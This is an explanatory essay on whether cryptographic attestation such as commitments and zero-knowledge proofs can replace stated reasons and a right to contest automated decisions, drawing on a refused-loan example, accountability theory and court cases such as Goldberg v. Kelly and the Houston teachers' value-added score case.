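# Can proof replace reasons? Attestation, explanation and the right to contest automated decisions

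## What do attestation, explanation and contestation mean?

Banks, employers and public agencies now use statistical models to make many decisions about people. They often keep the model secret, to protect a commercial asset or to stop applicants gaming it. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether a decision was sound, and lawyers and computer scientists have proposed different remedies. One is attestation, a checkable statement that a system or decision has some stated property, backed by a cryptographic proof, secure hardware or an auditor. Another is explanation, which gives a person information about how or why a decision about them came out as it did. A third is contestation, which means challenging a past decision as wrong in order to get it reviewed or reversed. Attestation is attractive because it lets the model stay secret, but it is disputed whether it can replace reasons and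 appeals for a person who never sees how the model reached its result.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's secret model estimates her chance of repaying it at 0.58, and the lender rejects her because it requires more than 0.60. But her file wrongly includes two missed payments by another person with the same name. With correct data, the model would have estimated 0.67, and the lender would have approved the loan.

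Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, supply a notation for such cases. The lender approves when p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ is the model's estimate and τ is the threshold, here 0.60. The model and the threshold are not at fault here, but x̃ differs from x, the applicant's true data. If the model's estimates are accurate, about a third of people with a score of 0.67 will default, so she might not repay, but the lender has decided to accept that risk. She claims only that she should have the loan under the lender's own rule, which makes her complaint a strong one. Most such disputes never reach a court, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, and in a negotiation it helps to hold the other side to a standard it already accepts.

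*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a form of attestation in which the decision maker publishes commitments, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes, to its policy, its input and its outcome. The decision maker then proves, without opening any of them, that the policy applied to the input gives the outcome. The proof would succeed in this case, because the namesake's missed payments are part of the sealed input and the model does return 0.58 for that input. The applicant would learn that the lender had applied its fixed policy to her file and had not refused her on a whim. She would still have no loan, but the lender could no longer alter the file unnoticed, so if a court later ordered it to open the envelope, the false entries would be there.

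Attestations can also cover a whole loan book. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes how a bank could prove aggregate fair-lending statistics to its supervisor without revealing its model or its customers' data. Such a statistic can be accurate even when one of the files behind it is wrong.

How much an explanation helps the applicant depends on which one she gets. If the lender cites recent missed payments, she will know at once that something is wrong. The lender might instead tell her that a somewhat higher income would have changed the decision, which may be just as true but won't alert her to the problem.

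An appeal lets her raise the objection. A reviewer who checks the two entries against her identity, removes them and reruns the model will get 0.67. But she has to know that there is something to object to, and a right of appeal does not by itself give her that information.

Much of the technical work on explanation has aimed instead at recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time while accepting the past decision as valid. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and tries to change both that fact and the decision, while a person contesting the decision maintains that she would have repaid all along. Advice to pay down a card balance might well lift this applicant over 0.60, but she would be making up for payments that a stranger missed.

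### To whom does the lender answer?

All of these safeguards are called accountability, a word people use loosely for almost any virtue in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it more narrowly as a social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person or a body, and need not be the actor's superior.

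Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition also fits a private lender fairly well. Consequences need only be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can include a power to block or amend the actor's decision, which is what a refused applicant mostly wants. Some forums have no power to punish. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a fault and recommend a remedy, but leave others to apply pressure. Transparency is not enough for accountability on this definition, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it.

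With a cryptographic proof, the forum is an official body rather than the person who receives the proof. Kroll and colleagues allow for sending the proof to that person along with the decision, and anyone with the right software may be able to verify it. But verification answers only one question, which the system's designers chose in advance, and the applicant cannot ask another. Kroll and colleagues leave further questions to a court or an oversight body with the power to make the lender open its commitments. In *ZK-SR117*, the bank examiner asks the questions. The applicant depends on one of these bodies taking an interest. All of them are forums in the full sense, and Bovens classes accountability to courts as legal and accountability to inspectors and auditors as administrative.

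An explanation at least addresses her, but it gives her only the first stage of Bovens's relation, the account. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, contrasts this with contestation. When an organisation explains a decision, it selects the content, the information flows one way, and the decision is treated as final. In contestation, the affected person directs the inquiry, and the decision is accepted as possibly wrong. Stewart's example is a loan applicant who is told that her credit history is insufficient but cannot check whether the lender assessed it correctly.

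In an appeal, the forum is whoever hears it, such as the lender's own complaints staff, an ombudsman or a judge. An internal reviewer is an awkward case because they work for the firm under review, though Bovens does count superiors within an organisation as forums. The applicant starts the process and has a say in what it examines, but she does not pass judgement herself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which applies Bovens's model to AI, treats contestation by affected people as a way of seeking accountability, in which they assert the standing of a forum. The organisation may comply, concede part of the demand, deflect it or refuse. Among other ways an appeal can fail, Stewart lists forums that have no clear criteria for success and successful challenges that correct nothing, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves the record unchanged.

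### Justifying a system, planning ahead and challenging a decision

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between justification, recourse and contestability. The distinction matters because each requires different information and gives the work to different people.

Justification, in their usage, concerns whether it is defensible to use the model at all, for everyone it decides about. This depends partly on whether the model predicts reliably. Developers usually check this by measuring its errors on data held back from training, which they can do even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. Justification also depends on moral questions: whether the model relies on legitimate considerations, whether it performs similarly for different groups, and whether what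 it predicts is a fair stand-in for what matters. In a well-known case that Huang and Grote cite, health costs did not adequately capture health needs. Ordinary applicants cannot carry out these evaluations, so experts have to, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so properly. The burden of proof therefore lies with the developers and the organisation that uses the model.

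Recourse concerns the next decision. It presumes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant sees no problem with the refusal and trusts that the advice accurately reflects how the model works. No one has to prove an error, because none is alleged, but the applicant has to make the effort to change.

Contestability concerns a decision already made. Huang and Grote define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding revocation, which for them includes a review, a correction or a rerun as well as an outright reversal. Here the parties are adversaries, and the burden of proof shifts to the applicant, who has to detect the error. She is badly placed to do so because the lender holds the model and the file, and may lose trust or incur liability if she finds one.

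The definition deliberately uses the word "information" instead of "explanation". Knowing how uncertain the model was about a case doesn't explain the result, but it could help someone argue that the result should not stand. When a record may be wrong, Huang and Grote think it is best simply to show people what is on file about them and ask whether it is right.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the evidence a challenger needs. The triggering standard requires evidence of a serious possibility of error, which warrants a review, while the overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. They base their account of contestability on the triggering standard, which is less demanding.

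In the loan example, bank statements showing that the applicant paid on time, or proof that she never held the account in question, should be enough to trigger a review, but they are not enough to overturn the refusal. The corrected information must also lead to a different decision, a condition that Freiesleben and colleagues include in their definition of incorrect data as a ground for reversal. Here it does, because the corrected estimate of 0.67 is above the threshold of 0.60. Had the corrected estimate been 0.59, the refusal would have stood despite the error. The applicant cannot work out which of these situations she is in, because that requires running the secret model.

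Attestation fits into this scheme a little awkwardly. A proof of aggregate lending statistics clearly belongs to the justification of the system. The proof that Kroll and colleagues propose is about a single decision, so it looks like something an individual could use. But it shows only that the general rule produced the decision, not whether the rule was applied to the right facts.

The boundaries of these terms are disputed. Alfrink and colleagues define contestability more widely, so that it also protects people against illegitimate and unjust systems. Huang and Grote reject this definition because showing that a model is defensible for a population may require different information from helping one person use a decision about her. They also cite Dishaw's opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision. If Dishaw is right,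 an attestation that hides the reasons cannot justify a refusal to the person refused, whatever else it proves.

### The case for proof and the case for a right to contest

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, dispute the assumption that transparency is the cure for unaccountable software. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It is insufficient partly because few people can read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Machine learning makes this worse, because the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from its data. Publication also doesn't prove that the official rule was followed. Someone picked for a tax audit may know the rule and still wonder whether an official singled them out on a whim.

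Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because a decision maker can prove the relevant facts about a rule while keeping the rule secret. The central fact to prove is procedural regularity, which means that every case is decided by the same rules, fixed in advance. On their account, this requires that the same policy produced each decision, that the decision maker settled and recorded the policy before knowing whom it would be deciding about, that anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the result, and that no interested party controlled any random element. Proving all of this directly addresses the suspicion that decisions are arbitrary, and lenders and tax authorities with good reasons for secrecy can do it without revealing their rules.

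The argument also opposes relying on individuals at all, because a regime in which everyone audits their own outcome would miss two problems. Discrimination shows up only when someone compares many cases, so a person examining her own decision may have no way to see it. People also do not complain about departures from the rule that favour them. Kroll and colleagues say that regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that transparency about a rule is no substitute for reviewing individual decisions. They intend their tools to give courts and overseers reliable evidence for such reviews.

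In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that proposals for regulating AI in the United States had concentrated on governing systems as a whole and on measures taken before a system goes into use. They also want individuals to have a right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process, the body of American law on the fair procedure owed to people whose interests are at stake. They sort the possible procedures into four archetypes. The European Union already has a right to contest automated decisions under Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which requires safeguards that include at least human intervention, a chance for people to express their point of view, and a chance to contest the decision.

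The best argument for adding the right is that the evidence that justifies a system doesn't show whether it is correct in a particular case. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in twenty, and its accuracy figure does not identify them. Sometimes the person can tell that the model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine a man whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a condition in which the body tends to hold too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The hospital could learn this by asking him, but not by testing the model on more people. Asking the refused applicant would likewise reveal that the payments were her namesake's.

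A right of this kind costs money, and some philosophers doubt that it is worth it. Huang and Grote discuss critics who would rather assess a model's effects on society, or have independent institutions establish its safety, roughly as with medicines. These critics also object to demanding more openness about software's decisions than institutions have ever shown about human ones. Grote argued for the approach used for medicines in earlier work with Paulo. He and Huang now reply that all these alternatives leave out the agency of the person concerned.

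Kroll and colleagues expect courts to examine particular decisions, and Kaminski and Urban would keep system-wide governance in place, so neither side rejects what the other wants. But the proof scheme helps an overseer who has already decided to look into a case, while the right to contest would let the applicant require someone to look into hers.

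## What are appeals and stated reasons for?

The right to contest a decision is much older than automated scoring. It comes from administrative law, which governs how public agencies treat people. Judges in this field have often had to decide why an agency must hear someone or give reasons. Most of the relevant rulings interpret the American guarantee of due process. The refused loan applicant could not invoke that guarantee, because it applies to governments, not private lenders, but the purposes that judges have found in hearings and reasons apply to her case too. These purposes are consistent rules, correct outcomes, being heard, legality, finding system-wide faults and being able to plan.

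### A hearing before the money stops

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible first discussed it with them. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. They could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person or question anyone who had given evidence against them. A full hearing was available only after the payments had ended. Juan DeJesus, one of the twenty people who sued, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not use drugs.

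The Court found nothing wrong with the letter, but ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before it stopped paying, because a person who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for officials to correct a mistake. The recipient had to be able to speak to an impartial decision maker, confront the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they could find one. Written statements were not enough, because many recipients could not write effectively and nobody writing in advance can respond to what the official turns out to find important.

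The main aim was a correct outcome. The Court was concerned that the city might have the facts wrong or might have misapplied its rules to the facts of a particular case. In the loan example, counting the namesake's missed payments against the applicant is a mistake of fact.

*Goldberg* also required the decision to rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. To show this, the official was to state the reasons and the evidence behind the decision. Reasons given for that purpose serve much the same function as an attestation, and for an automated decision a cryptographic proof might serve it better. This is because an official can leave the real motive out of a letter, but a proof that a fixed rule turned the recorded input into the outcome rules out a hidden motive at that step. The recipient would still not know the rule, however, and so could not object that the agency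 had misread the law.

Justice Black dissented, partly because the government would have to go on paying people to whom it owed nothing, with little hope of getting the money back. Six years later the Court gave that worry more weight. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man whose disability benefits had ended after a state agency concluded that he had recovered. The agency had told him its reasons and let him reply in writing, but he could get a hearing only afterwards, and the wait for a decision was more than a year. The Court held that this was enough. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the government owes someone:

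- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would take.

On the private interest, the Court observed that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. The risk of error also seemed lower, because these decisions are usually based on medical reports, and doctors can put their findings in writing. As for the government's interest, money spent on hearings for people who turn out to be ineligible may leave less for those who deserve help. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the Court was speculating about hardship. Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and his family was sleeping in one bed.

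The same analysis can apply to an automated benefit cut. In *Contestability*, Bellovin recalls the case of Walter Barry, whom Michigan refused assistance because a database listed a felony warrant against him. The database was wrong, and a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the state had denied Barry and others due process. However the court reached that result, the three factors support it. The private interest is as serious as in *Goldberg*. The risk of error is considerable when an agency relies on database matches, and a person who learns which warrant the agency relied on can often show that it belongs to somebody else. A proof that the software had run the match correctly would help Barry no more than it would help the loan applicant.

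To illustrate the cost of the safeguard, suppose the software flags 10,000 people a year, 500 of them wrongly, and a letter and short hearing cost $150 per person and catch 300 of the mistakes. The agency then spends $1.5 million, or $5,000 for each wrongful cut it prevents, which looks reasonable when the alternative is a family without food. Now suppose better data reduces the wrong flags to 20, of which hearings catch 12. Preventing one wrongful cut now costs $125,000, although each of those 12 families would lose as much as before.

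Under *Mathews*, an auditor's certificate of a low error rate could become an argument for giving people less of a hearing. The Court wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases", not in rare exceptions, shapes the rules. But it allowed the government to postpone Eldridge's hearing only after finding that he had notice of the case against him, that his representative could see everything the agency relied on, and that he could answer before the payments stopped. It also repeated that people must get some form of hearing before they finally lose property. *Mathews* would let a reliable agency simplify its procedure but offers little support for keeping the grounds of its decisions secret.

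### Reasons that a court can test

Stated reasons also let a court check that an agency acted within the law, but only if they are the agency's actual reasons. The leading American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but required the managers to surrender the shares they had bought at cost plus 4 per cent interest. The Commission found no fraud and said it was only applying the principles that courts had developed for trustees.

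The Court held that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order on a new basis, the agency's long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. This might well have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court refused to consider it and sent the case back. Judges are less strict with other institutions. The Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds Congress never stated, and an appeal court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason (Stack, 2007, *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*).

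The Court was stricter here because Congress had entrusted the policy judgement to the Commission, and judges who supplied a missing reason would be making the decision themselves. They also cannot review a decision without knowing the considerations behind it. For an automated decision, a cryptographic commitment would partly address this concern, because the agency could not substitute a more defensible rule after a challenge. But a judge has nothing to review until the agency opens the commitment, and even then the model may not show why the agency thought it lawful to use.

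*Chenery* also supports the goal of consistent rules. The Court said that an agency cannot penalise otherwise lawful conduct unless an authorised body has already prescribed a standard against it. The Commission had issued no general rule about managers' purchases, yet it denied these managers what some 6,000 other preferred shareholders would receive. Kroll and colleagues want to prove procedural regularity, which is close to this requirement and well suited to proof.

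Justice Black thought the majority had merely required the Commission "to use more words". He had a point, since a right to reasons can leave the outcome unchanged. The Commission later reached the same result with fuller reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

English courts have considered reasons more from the recipient's point of view. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), a House of Lords case, four men serving mandatory life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary, a government minister, had set the minimum time they must spend in prison for punishment and deterrence. The minister consulted the judges and then decided in private. The prisoners could work out the approximate length from the date of their first parole review, but they did not know why it was, say, fifteen years and not twelve.

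Lord Mustill, with whom the other judges agreed, accepted that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but held that fairness required them here. Before the decision, a prisoner had a right to argue for a shorter term, and he needed the gist of the judges' advice to use that right. Without it, "some supposed fact which he could controvert" might go unanswered. After the decision, he needed the minister's reasons to find out whether there was an error that would entitle a court to intervene.

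The government argued that each prisoner already knew the facts of his own crime and could deduce the rest. Lord Mustill replied that a prisoner knew what had been before the trial court but did not know how the judge and the minister had assessed it, or what else they had seen. The same reply applies to a lender that shows an applicant her file and proves that its model processed the file correctly, but does not tell her what counted against her. She could correct false entries, which is valuable, but could not object to the weight the model gave to the true ones.

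*Doody* also touches on planning. Lord Mustill said that an armed robber could consult a public scale of sentences and get a fair idea of what to expect, whereas a murderer had no such scale and his review date arrived "out of thin air". Knowing that the minister treated every prisoner consistently would not have told any of them how long to expect.

The duty to give reasons has limits even when a decision matters a good deal. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* describes a case in which Mr Justice Sedley declined to make a council explain a rating. He held that some decisions routinely require reasons because of their nature and impact, while others require them only when something about the particular decision makes an explanation necessary. The rating was of the second kind, and it was not aberrant enough to require an explanation.

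### Houston's secret teacher scores

A dispute about schoolteachers is probably the closest an American court has come to the question of attestation. From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District appraised its teachers partly on their pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS, which compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Teachers received one of five ratings based on the ratio of this difference to its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher with a ratio below −2 received the lowest rating.

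From 2012 to 2014 the district based half of a teacher's appraisal on pupil performance, and in 2012 low scores became a reason for not renewing a contract. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. About 20 per cent of these teachers left in the first year it kept count, and 25 per cent in the third.

SAS treated its formulas and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the underlying code than any teacher. The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct one that was discovered. It published an explanation that changing one teacher's information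 meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which might alter everyone else's results.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014, and their main argument succeeded before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Under earlier rulings in the region, a public school had to tell a teacher the cause of dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The court concluded that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to show errors. It drew on *Banks*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found cocaine in their urine. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had cross-examined its director, but the laboratory had destroyed the samples. The appeals court held that due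 process required a chance for the controllers to test the samples themselves.

The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that if secret algorithms were incompatible with due process, the remedy was to strike down the policy of using them for dismissals. The ruling only rejected the district's attempt to defeat the claim without a trial, but the parties then settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss anyone over a value-added score that the teacher could not "independently test or challenge". The union's local president said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

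SAS might have met this requirement with a cryptographic proof, partly because the court defined an accurate score narrowly. A score was accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly under its own formulas, from the right data, with properly tested and maintained software. SAS could have published commitments to its formulas and to the full table of pupils' results, then given each teacher a zero-knowledge proof that her score followed from the committed formulas and results. The proof would have revealed nothing else about them, so SAS could have kept them secret. Teachers could have checked the proof without trusting the district. It would also have been exact, which mattered because −1.99 and −2.01 fell into different ratings.

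The proof could have shown that all the scores came from the same table and that a particular program had run, but not that SAS's data were correct or that the program was free of mistakes. The district gave teachers their class lists, so a teacher might have spotted a wrong name on hers. But her score also depended on the results of other teachers' pupils, and the court was especially troubled that one wrong score could alter every other score in the district.

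The same difficulty arises in *Banks*, where the appeals court worried that the laboratory might have mixed up or damaged the samples, as well as tested them badly. A perfect record of how the machine analysed a bottle would not have shown whose urine was in it. A company selling proofs could argue that checking one counts as an independent test under the Houston settlement. Under the reasoning in *Banks*, that argument would probably fail unless teachers, or someone acting for them, could also check the data.

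Several of the teachers' other concerns fell outside the definition of accuracy. Education Week (2017) reported that the approach put some groups at risk of lower scores, including teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils. A proof that SAS had applied its formula correctly would not have shown that the formula was unbiased, or made the district correct a mistake once someone had found it.

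The teachers lost on all three of their other constitutional claims. The district court held that a government may use "blunt tools" to measure performance, that general information about the system gave teachers enough notice of what was expected of them, and that the district had not denied them equal protection. American constitutional law therefore requires less than the six goals do, and an attestation scheme could satisfy a court and still fall well short of them.

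### What the law fixes in advance

Under Texas law, a Houston teacher facing dismissal could have a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and address the board. These rights did not help against a score that nobody at the hearing could check. A right to contest depends on what the challenger can argue about as well as on the procedural steps, and Kaminski and Urban classify contestation procedures by both.

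They distinguish laws by how precisely they fix the procedure. Under a contestation rule, legislators or regulators set the details beforehand, such as the form of a complaint, the time allowed for making it and the deadline for a response. Under a contestation standard, they establish little more than that people may contest a decision, and whoever applies the law has to work out how. Their other distinction is between laws that mainly provide a procedure and laws that also give people substantive rights, which supply grounds for winning a challenge. The four legal schemes they study fit these categories roughly as follows.

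| | Mainly a procedure | Grounds as well |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright complaints | US Fair Credit Billing Act, for disputed card charges |
| Details left open | Right to contest automated decisions under the EU's data protection regulation | EU "right to be forgotten", for removing personal information |

If the law lists false entries on a file as a ground for contesting a decision and sets a deadline for the reply, the loan applicant knows what to send and when to expect an answer. The lender can handle thousands of such complaints cheaply and prove that it met the deadline. But a list drawn up in advance may omit her problem. An open standard lets her raise anything, but it leaves the lender to design the process in which it will defend its own decision.

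Public agencies face a further difficulty when their software considers only some of the factors that the law makes relevant. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) give the example of a benefit that depends on "medical necessity". The software may look for certain signs of necessity, but they argue that a claimant must be free to show it in other ways. An appeal that only reran the software would deny her that chance, even if it reproduced the first result exactly.

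### Quality control instead of hearings

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in the 1970s that quality control secures accuracy better than hearings do in mass benefit programmes. Appeals cover only the cases that someone chooses to pursue, so they miss mistakes in people's favour. An agency that reinvestigates a random sample of all its decisions can estimate how often it makes mistakes in either direction. It can then trace the errors to a cause, such as a confusing form or badly trained staff, and correct it for everyone, whereas a successful appeal may correct only one case.

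Appeals reveal little about the accuracy of decisions, as the figures in *Mathews* illustrate. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The rate was 12.2 per cent of all denials of benefits, and 3.3 per cent once the government excluded mistakes the agency had corrected at reconsideration. A reversal did not necessarily mean that the original decision had been wrong on the evidence then available, because claimants could add new evidence at any point. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling, and remarked that a court-style hearing is not always the most effective way to decide.

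Software makes quality control even more attractive because an agency can rerun every past decision overnight, which it could never do with caseworkers. Outsiders can confirm through an auditor or a proof that it did so. Houston's school district neither had its teachers' scores audited nor gave teachers an effective way to challenge them.

But quality control finds only the errors that reviewers can see. If they work from the same file as the original decision maker, they will repeat any mistake in it. Reviewing the loan application again would lead to the same refusal unless somebody asked the applicant about it. A sampling team that asked her would be giving her something like a hearing, but only if her case was in the sample.

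Appeals can also help an agency discover faults in the system. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the number and subject of the challenges they receive, because a high rate may mean that a system needs redesigning or even shutting down. They note that designers may train a system on bad data, the system may misstate the law, or an official may misread an unclear recommendation. A test of predictive accuracy could easily miss the last two. This only works if enough people appeal, and benefit systems have gone badly wrong for years while few people did.

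Accuracy is only part of what a hearing is for. The district court in Houston quoted *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), in which the Supreme Court said that due process should make a person feel fairly treated by the government, as well as reduce the risk of mistakes. That feeling is an awkward goal, because a courteous official who has already decided can produce it. The court also quoted a better test from *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), that the state "must listen to what he has to say", which requires someone whom the person's account could persuade.

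*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a paper on AI tools in courtrooms, considers utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of why this should matter. A utilitarian values a hearing for its results and could accept Mashaw's substitute if it prevented more mistakes for the same money. Theories based on dignity or rights hold that people are owed a say in decisions about them even if their say changes nothing. Relational theories focus on what people learn about their standing in the community from how they are treated. Mashaw's argument is therefore strongest if hearings exist only to prevent errors, and even then, errors that only the affected person can identify are a problem for it.

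### Is there a right to an explanation?

Philosophers have recently had a similar argument about explanations. In 2022, Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote present her view, people need to be able to stand up for their own interests when institutions make decisions about them, which requires knowing something about how those decisions are made. The ability to contest past decisions is central to her case, but she is also concerned with people's ability to navigate society's rules in pursuit of their future goals.

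Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if society works in a sufficiently regular, understandable and correctable way. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien add that advice on how to obtain a better decision is valuable only if the person can follow it and it suits their circumstances. Advice to be younger, for example, meets neither condition. An attestation can show that the rules are regular, but people also need to understand the rules in order to plan.

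Some objections concern how much explanation institutions can reasonably be expected to give. Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a right to explanation would demand more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice now provide. They would thoroughly revise the right or reject it. A bank that had to explain its model but not a loan officer's hunches might keep relying on the hunches, which would not help applicants. *Doody* partly answers the charge that such a right holds software to a higher standard than people. Long before opaque software became a concern, the House of Lords required a human decision maker to give reasons because so much depended on the decision. But the same judgment denied that reasons are due for every administrative decision, so it does not support a right to have everything explained.

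Other objections concern whether explanations would work. Taylor doubts that the explanations available for algorithms reliably identify what made the difference, or take enough account of context. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that most people lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret them correctly. The Houston teachers had an expert paid for by their union and still could not check a score. But an explanation that only a specialist can use may still help people who have a representative, and *Goldberg* already requires an agency to fit its procedure to the capacities of the people it hears.

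Huang and Grote think that counterfactual explanations, which state what change in a person's data would have changed the decision, avoid some of these problems. They are easy to produce and do not require anyone to examine the model's inner workings. Most people can follow them, since psychologists find that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how things might have gone differently. But Huang and Grote doubt that these explanations give people good grounds for a challenge when the error lies in the data.

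Other philosophers doubt the foundation of Vredenburgh's argument more than its conclusion. Grant and colleagues, Dishaw, and Lazar hold, in different ways, that self-advocacy alone cannot establish a right to explanation, which must rest on some more basic or additional value. This affects whether anything could replace an explanation. If the right exists only so that people can defend their interests, an organisation might satisfy it by other means, such as showing people their files, guaranteeing a serious review and attesting to the rest. On Dishaw's view of justification, no such arrangement would be enough, because it would still withhold the reasons.

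### What would count as meeting each goal

- Consistent rules: an outsider can verify procedural regularity, meaning one rule for every case, fixed in advance.
- Correct outcomes: the facts on file are true and the rule fits them, and when either condition fails, someone finds the mistake and reverses the decision.
- Being heard: the person can give their own account, in a form they can manage, to someone who must consider it and has the power to change the result.
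- Legality: a court or similar body can see the grounds on which the organisation actually relied, test them against the law and refuse any that it invents later.
- Finding system-wide faults: someone looks for patterns across many decisions and complaints, and the organisation also corrects the cases of people who never complained.
- Being able to plan: people can find out beforehand what will count for or against them, and the rule stays in force long enough for them to act on it.

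## What can cryptography prove about a secret decision?

An outsider would normally have to see a lender's rule to check that the lender applies the same one to every applicant. Cryptography can make this unnecessary. The lender can use a commitment to fix a secret file on a known date, and a zero-knowledge proof to establish facts about that file without revealing it. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can provide similar evidence, but only to people who trust the chip's maker.

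### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A computer calculates a commitment from a file, m, and a secret random number, ρ. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes this as com = Commit(m; ρ). The lender publishes com, a short string of characters, and keeps m and ρ secret. To open the commitment later, the lender reveals m and ρ, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it gives the same string.

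A good commitment is hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different file that fits the same com. Hiding depends on the random number. Without it, someone who knew that m was either "approve" or "refuse" could calculate the string for each and see which one the lender had published.

Commitments do not stop every kind of cheating. Kroll and colleagues point out that a lender could publish a string it cannot open, or destroy the key to a genuine one. A court would know that something was wrong but not what the lender was hiding. It could punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing file, but it would be better to rule out such cheating at the start, which zero-knowledge proofs make possible.

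In a zero-knowledge proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A claimant can prove that she qualifies without telling the agency what she earns.

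The value of a proof about hidden data depends on how reliably the data is tied to the facts. By itself, the proof in the example shows only that the claimant knows a number below 30,000, which anyone could prove. The agency also has to tie that number to her actual earnings, for instance by requiring her to use a figure that the tax office has signed.

Luck and colleagues list three properties such proofs need. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds, which protects an honest lender from false accusations. Soundness, the property an applicant relies on, means a prover who succeeds must hold secret data that fit the statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that such data exist, so the lender's model stays secret.

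To produce a proof, the lender's computer rewrites the whole calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. "Greater than" has no natural meaning in this arithmetic, so even comparing an estimate with a threshold requires an indirect method. Suppose the lender stores its estimates as whole numbers, so that 0.58 becomes 5,800 and the threshold of 0.60 becomes 6,000. To justify a refusal, it proves that the threshold minus the estimate, here 200, appears in a public table of small numbers from zero upwards. For an estimate of 6,700, the difference would be −700, whose remainder is an enormous number that is not in the table.

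The prover encodes these steps in polynomials, and the verifier tests the polynomials at random points instead of repeating the steps. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail if the verifier has vastly more than d points to choose from. In *Sable*, a proof system for language models, Solberg (2026) bounds the error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, or about one in 10³¹. Many systems replace the verifier's random choices with values calculated from the proof itself. The lender can then send the proof as a file with the refusal letter, and anybody can check it, even years later.

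### From a sealed rule to an opened record

Kroll and colleagues combine these tools in a protocol that has four stages:

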